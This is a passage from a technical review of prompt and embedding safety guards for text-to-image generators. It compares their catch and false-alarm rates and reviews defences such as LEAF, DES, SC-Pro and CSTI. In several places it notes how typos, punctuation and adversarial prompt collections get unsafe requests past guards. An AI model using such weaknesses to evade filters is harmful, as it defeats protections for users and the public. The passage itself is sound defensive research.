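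The test by Qi and colleagues gives a second set of results for GuardT2I. The table shows the share of each group that the guards flagged. A better guard flags more of the unsafe prompts and fewer of the harmless captions.

| Prompts | Latent Guard, tested by Wang and colleagues | GuardT2I, tested by Wang and colleagues | GuardT2I, tested by Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 24.5% (milder), 35.8% (more harmful) | 59.3% (milder), 61.6% (more harmful) | 74.5% (sexual), 66.3% (other) |
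| SneakyPrompt | 24.3% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 77.5% | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.2% | 100.0% | 99.2% (sexual), 97.7% (other) |
| P4D | 63.6% | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Harmless COCO captions | 14.0% | 7.8% | 47.7% |
| Harmless Conceptual Captions | – | – | 72.8% |

The two teams roughly agree on how many unsafe prompts GuardT2I catches but report very different false alarm rates. It blocked 7.8% of COCO captions in one test and 47.7% in the other. Wang and colleagues had removed captions with sensitive words, but COCO consists of everyday photo captions, so that can hardly explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

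Both tests also included another moderator, NSFW-text-classifier, which blocked 35.3% of the COCO captions in one and 35.1% in the other. The two sets of captions were therefore about equally difficult for it, so GuardT2I's different results are more likely due to how the teams ran GuardT2I than to the captions.

A stricter threshold can't fully explain why one test of GuardT2I had six times as many false alarms as the other. Tightening a threshold blocks more harmless prompts and also catches more unsafe ones, but on MMA-Diffusion, GuardT2I caught slightly fewer unsafe prompts in the test with more false alarms. The two versions must have scored some prompts differently, perhaps because they used different word lists, settings or similarity models. Qi and colleagues don't give the threshold they used for GuardT2I, so it is hard to say more.

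Neither figure is a safe estimate of GuardT2I's false-alarm rate, and the 19% average that its developers reported lies between the two. An operator should measure the rate on their own users' prompts before relying on the guard. The high rate on Conceptual Captions fits the explanation that GuardT2I blocks what its language model can't reproduce, since these captions come from descriptions that website owners attached to their pictures and are more varied than COCO's. Deliberate typos, which none of these captions had, would presumably raise the rate further.

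Wang and colleagues' results also test the earlier prediction that GuardT2I will let through openly worded unsafe requests unless they contain a listed word. GuardT2I caught 86.4% of 500 prompts from the forum 4chan, mostly openly derogatory statements, and 79.0% of the unsafe captions from LAION-COCO, the collection it was trained on.

Those rates are higher than the prediction suggests. The LAION-COCO captions are mainly sexual, so the word check may have caught most of them. The forum posts are unlike picture captions, and the language model may have reproduced them badly, in which case GuardT2I blocked them for the wrong reason. Latent Guard did better on the forum posts, at 97.2%, as expected of a guard that looks for forbidden concepts. Neither set directly tests short, plain captions about violence, so these results don't refute the prediction for those captions.

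### Misses that lead to an unsafe picture

The rates in these two comparisons count verdicts on prompts, so they don't measure how many misses were harmful. Many unsafe prompts don't reliably produce an unsafe picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generated pictures from several prompt collections and found that 32.0% of those from I2P were unsafe, compared with 45.5% of those from Unsafe Diffusion.

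In the test by Qi and colleagues, GuardT2I missed 33.7% of the non-sexual prompts in I2P. If 32% of the pictures from those non-sexual prompts were unsafe, about 11% of all the pictures would be unsafe ones that the guard let through. This estimate assumes that the missed prompts are as likely to produce unsafe pictures as the others. That seems reasonable for GuardT2I, which caught the milder and the more harmful I2P prompts at nearly the same rate. Latent Guard caught a noticeably larger share of the more harmful prompts than of the milder ones, so a larger share of its misses would probably have been harmless.

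The T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark was built to exclude unsafe prompts that don't produce unsafe pictures. It has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including violence, drugs, copyrighted characters and political figures. For each prompt, the generator makes two pictures, and a vision-language model checks them for the details that human annotators identified as unsafe. The prompt counts as a success if at least one picture contains them. A filter is penalised for missing a prompt only if a resulting picture is unsafe, so only harmful misses count.

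Unfortunately, the benchmark's main comparison includes neither Latent Guard nor GuardT2I. Zhang and colleagues tested four simpler filters and a combination of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Filter | Prompts that led to an unsafe picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| Q16, an image classifier for other unsafe content | 51.0% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 17.0% |
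| Word blacklist | 11.9% |
| All four | 8.9% |

The blacklist's good result calls for some caution because Zhang and colleagues wrote its word list for the benchmark's categories. The comparison also contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. For example, the text classifier cut the rate from 79.0% to 17.0%, but it blocked about 35% of harmless COCO captions in the two other tests.

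In its present form, the benchmark is also unsuitable for studying typos. A language model polished all the prompts to make them clear and fluent, which will have removed most misspellings and clumsy phrases. A guard could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail on the same requests as real users would type them.

Misses are probably becoming more harmful as generators improve. Without a filter, 79.0% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 92.3% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 90.3% in HiDream. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models follow instructions better. The result for Stable Diffusion 3 is somewhat inflated, because the team had used that model and FLUX to discard prompts that didn't work. They didn't use HiDream to select prompts, so its result is better evidence.

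The same improvement could help the generator understand misspelt prompts. A typo that gets an unsafe prompt past the guard would then be less likely to spoil the picture. It is unknown whether the better encoder helps the guard as much.

Automatic checkers can disagree about how many pictures are unsafe. *PromptGuard* used two of them on pictures from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the violent prompts, one checker classed 30.0% of the pictures as unsafe and the other 43.7%. For the political prompts, the first classed 36.2% as unsafe and the second 21.8%. The same guard could therefore appear to let through many prompts that produce unsafe pictures, or few, depending on the checker.

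Independent measurements can agree quite well, however. Jing and colleagues found that SafeGuider reduced the share of unsafe pictures for sexual I2P prompts from 72.6% to 11.4%, a fall of 84%. Qi and colleagues had reported that it removed 83% of the nudity in pictures from such prompts. The two measures differ, but the similar result adds some credibility because Jing's team, as rivals, had no reason to overstate how well SafeGuider works. These figures include pictures that SafeGuider generated from altered embeddings after flagging the prompt, so they don't show how often its recogniser missed an unsafe prompt.

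### The missing test of ordinary rewording

Neither the papers on Latent Guard, GuardT2I, SafeGuider and AEIOU nor the later comparisons report a controlled test that applies typos, changes of case, punctuation and paraphrases to the same prompts and records the guard's verdict each time. Small changes of wording do move CLIP's embeddings, but any estimate of how often this changes a guard's verdict is an inference, and so is the claim that the resulting pictures would still be unsafe.

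Latent Guard's synonym test comes closest to measuring how often a change of wording leads a guard to the wrong verdict. For the training concepts, accuracy was four percentage points lower when a synonym replaced the listed word. If the threshold and the safe half of the test prompts stayed the same, the whole loss came from the unsafe half, where the detection rate fell by about eight percentage points. This is a net figure, because some synonyms may have turned a miss into a detection. The test also doesn't measure the effect of typos, which, unlike synonyms, don't give the encoder another familiar word.

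A proper test would take unsafe and harmless prompts, make several edited versions of each, and record both the guard's verdict and its score, which shows how close each prompt came to the threshold. The tester would then generate several pictures from each version, using the same starting noise for the original and the edited prompt, and have people check whether the forbidden content was still there. The harmless prompts should include gloomy subjects, rare words and sentences by non-native speakers.

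Changing only the case of a prompt would make a useful control. CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lowercase, so if the verdict of a guard that uses only CLIP's embedding changed, something would be wrong with the test. GuardT2I may be an exception, because its similarity check also uses the original text, and the model that does the check may be case-sensitive.

The test would have to be fairly large. If one typo in a hundred changed the verdict, 1,000 edited prompts would give only about ten changes, too few to tell whether typos matter more than punctuation. Including more prompts that score near the threshold would produce more changes for the same effort, but the tester would have to weight the results by how common such prompts are among real users.

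## Making the encoder steadier and adding checks after it

Most embedding guards leave the text encoder unchanged, so they inherit its sensitivity to spelling. One fix is to retrain the encoder until a misspelt prompt has nearly the same embedding as the correctly spelt one. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, a method that does this for CLIP. Operators can also correct the prompt before encoding it, or add checks that depend less on a single embedding.

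### How LEAF trains a text encoder

LEAF stands for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For example, the distance between "phto" and "photo" is 1.

Elias Abad Rocamora and the rest of the LEAF team start with two copies of CLIP's text encoder. One copy, $f_0$, stays as it is, and training adjusts the other, $f_\theta$:

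$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\substack{d(x_i,\,x_i') \le k \\ x_i' \in C(x_i)}} \big\| f_0(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i') \big\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a caption, $x_i'$ an altered copy, $d$ the Levenshtein distance, $k$ the largest number of edits allowed and $C(x_i)$ the set of permitted copies. The maximum finds the copy whose embedding is furthest from that of the original caption. The minimum then adjusts the encoder to bring the two embeddings closer together.

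Suppose the correct caption has the embedding (3, 4), and three misspelt copies have the embeddings (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 2). Their squared distances from the correct caption are 1, 1 and 8, so training focuses on the third copy, which is the farthest away. If training moves that copy's embedding to (4, 3), the squared distance falls to 2.

LEAF always trains the new encoder to match the old encoder's embedding, so a generator can use the new encoder without retraining its image network. A guard trained on the old encoder might also keep working, but its operator should recheck the threshold because LEAF slightly moves the embeddings of correctly spelt text too.

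Testing every possible edit during training would take too long. LEAF tries 50 random positions in each caption, keeps the most damaging one, and then tries 50 random characters there. With a small CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 captions. A more thorough search took 118 seconds and made the encoder hardly any more robust.

The team trained the final encoders with $k = 1$ for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions, using one Nvidia A100. The method needs no images or safety labels. The search alone would take about 17 hours at the small model's speed, but the final encoders were larger.

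### Why LEAF leaves out edits that form new words

Changing a single character can change the meaning of a prompt. In the LEAF team's examples, "bear" becomes "beer" and "bananas" becomes "bandanas", and the generator correctly draws the new object. An encoder that gave both words in a pair the same embedding would work less well, so LEAF excludes edits that create a new English word.

The team measured the effect of this rule on ImageNet, where CLIP matches pictures to the names of objects. Accuracy was 74.7% before the text encoder's training. It fell to 72.6% with the rule and to 65.5% without it. With two edits per caption and no rule, it fell to 53.3%. Dropping the rule improved robustness to misspelt text by only three or four percentage points.

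Without the rule, the embeddings of different object names also moved closer together. That would be a serious defect in a guard's encoder, because the guard has to distinguish "a man holding a gun" from "a man holding gum".

LEAF's published algorithm accepts an edit only if the altered caption contains fewer words from its English dictionary than the original. Changing "photo" to "phto" qualifies because it breaks a word. Adding a full stop at the end probably doesn't, since it leaves every word intact. LEAF may therefore get little direct training on the punctuation changes that scored highest on the brittleness index. Misspelling a name doesn't qualify if the dictionary lacks that name. The algorithm also accepts a few edits that produce real words, such as "smurf", because the dictionary lacks them.

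### Results with a few wrong characters

The LEAF team tested whether CLIP ViT-L/14 could still recognise the topic of a news item after a search program made the most damaging one-character change. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text half of this model. The team used one picture for each of the four topics, and CLIP chose the picture most similar to the text. Some versions of CLIP also had a robust image encoder, which the team had trained to resist small changes to pixels.

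| Robust encoders | News, unaltered | News, one worst-case character | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| Image only | 78.7% | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| Text only | 73.9% | 60.1% | 73.4% |
| Text and image | 78.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% |

A one-character change lowered accuracy by 29.7 percentage points with the ordinary text encoder and 13.8 with the robust one, so LEAF prevented about half of the loss. The robust image encoder raised accuracy on altered news to 63.2%, but it raised accuracy on unaltered news by even more, so it probably didn't help with misspellings specifically. The robust text encoder lowered accuracy by half a point on unaltered news and three points on ImageNet.

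The text-only version of the test is more relevant to Latent Guard, which compares text with text. In this version, phrases such as "Business News" represented the topics. Editing one character lowered the ordinary encoder's accuracy from 54.8% to 17.9%. The robust encoder's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 34.7%, a loss of about a third. Some of this loss is reasonable, because the news tests allowed edits that form new words, which can change the meaning.

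In image search on COCO, ordinary encoders ranked the right photo first for 49.11% of unaltered captions, and robust text and image encoders did so for 48.71%. With two worst-case character edits per caption, the ordinary encoders fell to 30.66% and the robust ones to 40.22%. For the largest model in this test, switching to robust encoders lowered the score on unaltered captions more, from 60.64% to 55.98%.

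The team also put the robust text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated pictures from COCO captions. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered and correct captions. CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the correct caption, and the last two columns show how often the generator's own filter flagged a picture as unsafe.

| Worst-case characters | Similarity, CLIP | Similarity, LEAF | CLIPScore, CLIP | CLIPScore, LEAF | Flagged, CLIP | Flagged, LEAF |
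|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 31.50 | 31.00 | 0.64% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 0.96% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 2.16% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 2.70% | 1.44% |

When one character was wrong, LEAF kept the embedding much closer to the original but hardly improved the picture. This is probably because its training objective covers only the EOS embedding, the one vector that summarises the caption, while Stable Diffusion generates images from the vectors of all tokens. If so, LEAF would help SafeGuider, which uses the EOS embedding, more than Latent Guard, which uses every token's vector.

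The flagged pictures are rare evidence that misspelling a harmless prompt can set off a safety filter. Two wrong characters more than tripled the share of flagged pictures with the ordinary encoder, but the share rose only slightly with LEAF. However, the edits were worst-case, and the filter examined pictures rather than prompt embeddings. It is also unclear whether the filter was mistaken or the misspelt captions had produced unsafe pictures.

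### An outside test, and the gap for paraphrases

The robust encoder FARE2-H14 in Tran and Rossetto's study is almost certainly a LEAF model. Its full name in the study includes "rho50", "k1" and "constrained", which match LEAF's 50 trials, single edit and rule against new words. The model page for *Robustness in Both Domains* uses the same naming pattern, and Tran and Rossetto cite that paper for the model.

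Their study is therefore an independent test of LEAF, using everyday edits instead of worst-case ones. FARE2-H14 was one of the two encoders least affected by typos and punctuation changes, but paraphrases and shortened queries still changed its search results a good deal.

However, the test doesn't isolate the text encoder, because search results also depend on the image encoder. Tran and Rossetto's model probably had both retrained, since "FARE2" refers to a fine-tuned image encoder on LEAF-CLIP, the account where the team publishes its models.

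The LEAF team didn't study synonyms or paraphrases, so LEAF is a repair for misspellings only. They left out edits that replace whole words because such edits often change the meaning, and they cite a study in which 56.5% did. Tran and Rossetto mention earlier work on training CLIP with paraphrases, which might complement LEAF.

No published guard seems to use a robust encoder yet. *InGuard* lists resistance to deliberate rewording as a next step for its guard. An operator who tried LEAF would do best to replace the encoder for both the generator and the guard, so that both still work from the same embedding.

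### What recoverable text could mean for a translating guard

Robust embeddings also make it easier to recover the original text. The LEAF paper tested this on 100 COCO captions, using a search program to find text whose embedding matched each caption's. The program recovered 34.4% of the captions' words with the ordinary ViT-L/14 encoder and 46.4% with the robust version. It recovered the word order poorly in both cases.

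If more of the wording were recoverable, GuardT2I's language model might reproduce harmless prompts more accurately and cause fewer false alarms. But it is a trained model, not a search, so it may already recover the words that the search missed.

Better translations could also weaken the guard, which relies mainly on mismatches between a prompt and its translation. If a robust embedding preserved more of an encoder-targeted prompt's odd wording, the translation would match the prompt better and the guard might let the prompt through. The LEAF team recovered only ordinary captions, so their result doesn't show which effect would be larger. Testing this would require retraining GuardT2I's language model on the robust embeddings and measuring both false alarms and misses.

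### Correcting the prompt before encoding

A spelling corrector is simpler than a new encoder. It would turn "phto" back into "photo" before the tokenizer splits the word, and the same step could remove a stray full stop. Tran and Rossetto suggest normalising search queries this way, or training an extra layer that maps noisy queries to steadier embeddings, but they tested neither.

*Robustness in Both Domains* reports that researchers first expected correctors to be a sufficient defence against character edits, but later work showed that a determined attacker can easily defeat them. A corrector might still deal with most accidental misspellings, which are far more common than deliberate ones among ordinary users.

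Spelling correctors make mistakes, especially with rare words, names, dialect and foreign words. A corrector that changed "gnu" to "gun" would make a harmless wildlife prompt look suspicious. Correctors also don't help with paraphrases.

The operator has to decide whether to send the corrected prompt to the generator as well as the guard. If only the guard receives it, the guard may check a different request from the one the generator draws. But correcting the generator's prompt too would prevent a user from asking for a shop sign with a deliberate misspelling. A compromise is to leave the generator's prompt unchanged and have the guard check both the original and the corrected version. With Latent Guard, the second check would take about a millisecond. Blocking the prompt if either version fails would reduce misses but add false alarms.

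### Moving unsafe prompts to safe regions

In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung retrain the encoder to give unsafe prompts the embeddings of harmless ones. With their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), the generator draws something harmless, and no guard has to refuse the request.

DES first chooses a destination for each unsafe training prompt. It takes the safe prompt whose embedding $s^*$ is least similar to the unsafe one. Ahn and Jung noticed that even these safe embeddings had a slight similarity to the embedding $n$ of the word "nudity", so they subtract that direction:

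$$t = s^* - a\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The scale $a$ is 200 in their tests. As a two-dimensional example, let "nudity" point along (1, 0) and let the safe embedding be (1, 3). The similarity between them is 0.32. Subtracting (2, 0) from the safe embedding gives a target of (−1, 3), whose similarity to "nudity" is −0.32.

Training then reduces a sum of three losses:

$$L = 0.3\,L_{\text{safe}} + 0.7\,(L_{\text{unsafe}} + L_{\text{nudity}})$$

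$L_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the cosine distance between an unsafe prompt's new embedding and its target. $L_{\text{nudity}}$ pulls the word "nudity" towards the embedding of an empty prompt, so that it loses its meaning. $L_{\text{safe}}$ keeps safe prompts near their old embeddings, but by design this constraint is weaker for prompts that resemble "nudity".

The training data were 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe sexual prompts from CoPro, the dataset built for Latent Guard. Training takes 90 seconds, and the new encoder adds no time to image generation.

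On the I2P prompts, a detector found 851 exposed body parts in pictures from standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 with DES, 15 of which were feet, bellies or armpits. Across several collections of unsafe prompts, 0.52% of prompts still succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DES, and 9.47% on FLUX.1 with DES. Ahn and Jung report that these rates are 63.9% and 76.5% lower than those of the best earlier methods. The improvement on FLUX.1, from about 40%, matters more because the earlier rate on Stable Diffusion was already only about 1.4%.

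Images generated from harmless COCO captions stayed about as good as before. Their FID, where lower is better, improved from 16.57 to 15.44, while their caption-matching score fell from 26.46 to 25.52.

These averages could hide harm to prompts close to the forbidden subject. A request for a classical nude or a breastfeeding leaflet resembles "nudity", so $L_{\text{safe}}$ protects it less, and the problem would hardly show up with everyday photo captions. The user would get an odd picture with no explanation, which may be more confusing than a refusal.

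DES also covers only the subjects in its training data. Ahn and Jung used another 8,931 pairs to extend it to violence and illegal activities. None of DES's losses compares a misspelt prompt with the correctly spelt version, so there is little reason to expect it to make the encoder less sensitive to typos.

An operator who combined DES with an embedding guard would have to run the guard on the original encoder, because the new one gives unsafe requests harmless-looking embeddings that the guard would pass. The resulting images should also be harmless, but the operator would no longer notice someone repeatedly making unsafe requests.

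### Changing the input on purpose

Sensitivity to small changes can also help a defender. In *SC-Pro*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that prompts built to evade a safety check often stop working when the embedding moves slightly. Their method makes 16 versions of each request and checks the picture from each one. It needs no training and works with existing image checkers.

The simpler variant, spherical probing, keeps the original embedding $p$ as one version and adds random noise of a fixed length to make the others:

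$$p_i = p + \eta\sqrt{d}\,\frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|}$$

Here $r_i$ is a random vector, $d$ is the number of values in the embedding, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. For Stable Diffusion, $\eta$ was 0.15. A second variant, circular probing, takes points around a circle that passes through the original.

The system passes a request only if the share of pictures the checker labels safe is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the checker passes the original picture but flags five of the other 15. The safe share is 11/16, or about 0.69, so the system blocks the request, although the checker alone would have passed it.

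Park and colleagues tested SC-Pro with the checker built into Stable Diffusion and with another image checker, MHSC. The table shows the share of requests that passed with spherical probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Prompts | Built-in checker | With SC-Pro | MHSC | With SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 88.7% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 67.3% | 18.7% | 63.0% | 38.7% |
| I2P | 48.7% | 12.3% | 50.8% | 24.5% |
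| MMA-Diffusion | 30.3% | 2.8% | 19.5% | 6.3% |

With the built-in checker, SC-Pro let through far fewer unsafe prompts but blocked 11.3% of harmless ones, up from 1.3%. The built-in checker alone would also catch more unsafe prompts if it were strict enough to block 11% of harmless ones, so only part of the gain may come from the probing. The result with MHSC is more convincing because the share of I2P prompts that passed fell by half, while false alarms rose only from 1.2% to 2.5%.

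The main obstacle is time. Yang and colleagues measured 17.8 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so 16 pictures would take almost five minutes. Park and colleagues also offer a version that makes the test pictures with a one-step generator, which processes about 30 times as many requests in the same time.

SC-Pro can't catch kinds of unsafe content that its checker is unable to detect. If the checker can't detect gore, it will probably pass all 16 pictures of a gory scene. With Q16, a checker for a wider range of unsafe content, 74.5% of the I2P prompts still passed.

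The same idea would take much less compute with an embedding guard, which doesn't need a picture. An operator could make several misspelt or repunctuated copies of a prompt and run Latent Guard on each. If the verdicts differed, the prompt would lie close to the threshold, and the operator could send it to a slower check instead of refusing it. This would take a few milliseconds per prompt but would miss any prompt that the guard consistently misjudges.

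### Checking while the picture forms

Li and colleagues use the image network's response to the prompt instead of the embedding. Their method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), compares the internal activations behind the network's two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt:

$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

where $H_t$ contains the activations of one middle layer at step $t$. The generator computes both sets anyway. For each channel of the layer, CSTI calculates the average difference across the picture and the root mean square, which measures the size of the differences regardless of sign.

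Suppose a channel's differences at four places in the picture are 2, −2, 2 and −2. Their average is 0, but their root mean square is 2, so the average alone would miss the response. CSTI caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts across all tests when it used both numbers, compared with 85.9% when it used only averages.

CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier then turns them into a risk score, and the generator stops if the score is too high. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and each subject, using 144 examples of the subject, 256 harmless ones and no encoder-targeted prompts.

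To set the threshold, CSTI compares each new score with those of 200 other harmless prompts. It blocks a request only if at most 14 of the 200 score as high or higher. This should keep the false-positive rate at or below 7.5% if future harmless prompts resemble the 200. When Li and colleagues used the same procedure with a single step instead of three, the rate was 10.4% to 15.9%, so their harmless test prompts probably differed from the 200. With all three steps, the rate was 4.2%.

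In the main comparison, every detector's threshold was set to block 5% of harmless prompts. The comparison included three other checks that work during generation: IGD classifies the estimated noise, Wukong uses early features of the image network, and DAG uses the network's attention maps. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts caught on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over six collections about nudity and two about violence.

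| Detector | Stage of the check | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Before generation | 22.1% | 27.8% |
| Latent Guard | Before generation | 43.3% | 37.3% |
| GuardT2I | Before or alongside generation | 58.4% | 21.4% |
| DAG | During generation | 74.7% | 33.4% |
| Wukong | During generation | 88.2% | 85.6% |
| IGD | During generation | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| CSTI | During generation | 97.2% | 92.3% |

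GuardT2I's weak result on violence partly fits the prediction that it would pass violent prompts. But it caught only 25.1% of the prompts from Ring-A-Bell, one of the two violence collections, even though their odd wording should have set off the similarity check. In the test by Qi and colleagues, it had caught nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's non-sexual prompts but with far more false alarms, so the threshold evidently matters a great deal.

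The comparison somewhat favours CSTI because its classifiers specialised in the subject of each test, whereas Latent Guard and GuardT2I have to cover all subjects at once. CSTI's developers also ran all the rival systems themselves. But Wukong and IGD also did much better than the prompt guards, which suggests that the image network's activity contains useful evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden requests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI blocked 5.3% of them, Latent Guard 16.4% and GuardT2I 32.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, CSTI blocked 8.3%. Trainable systems had 200 similar prompts to learn from, while the others ran as released, so the gap may reflect this training as well as the designs.

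Stopping at step 15 saves 61 to 72% of the generation time, compared with checking the finished picture. On Z-Image, a slow generator, CSTI takes 23.5 seconds to refuse a request that would take 62.4 seconds to complete. A prompt guard saves more time because it can refuse before generation starts.

Checks during generation may let through fewer forbidden images from misspelt prompts than an embedding guard does. If the image network begins to draw something forbidden despite the typo, its activations should show it. The warning signs should disappear only when the typo also keeps the forbidden content out of the image. A test with typos would have to confirm this.

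CSTI relies on the estimate for the empty prompt, which many fast generators skip to save time. These generators may also finish in far fewer than 15 steps. Their operators would have to run the extra estimate or use a check such as FlowGuard, which turns the unfinished picture into a rough image for a classifier. *InGuard* combined an embedding check with a check of the unfinished picture and produced safe results for 97.9 to 98.8% of prompts.
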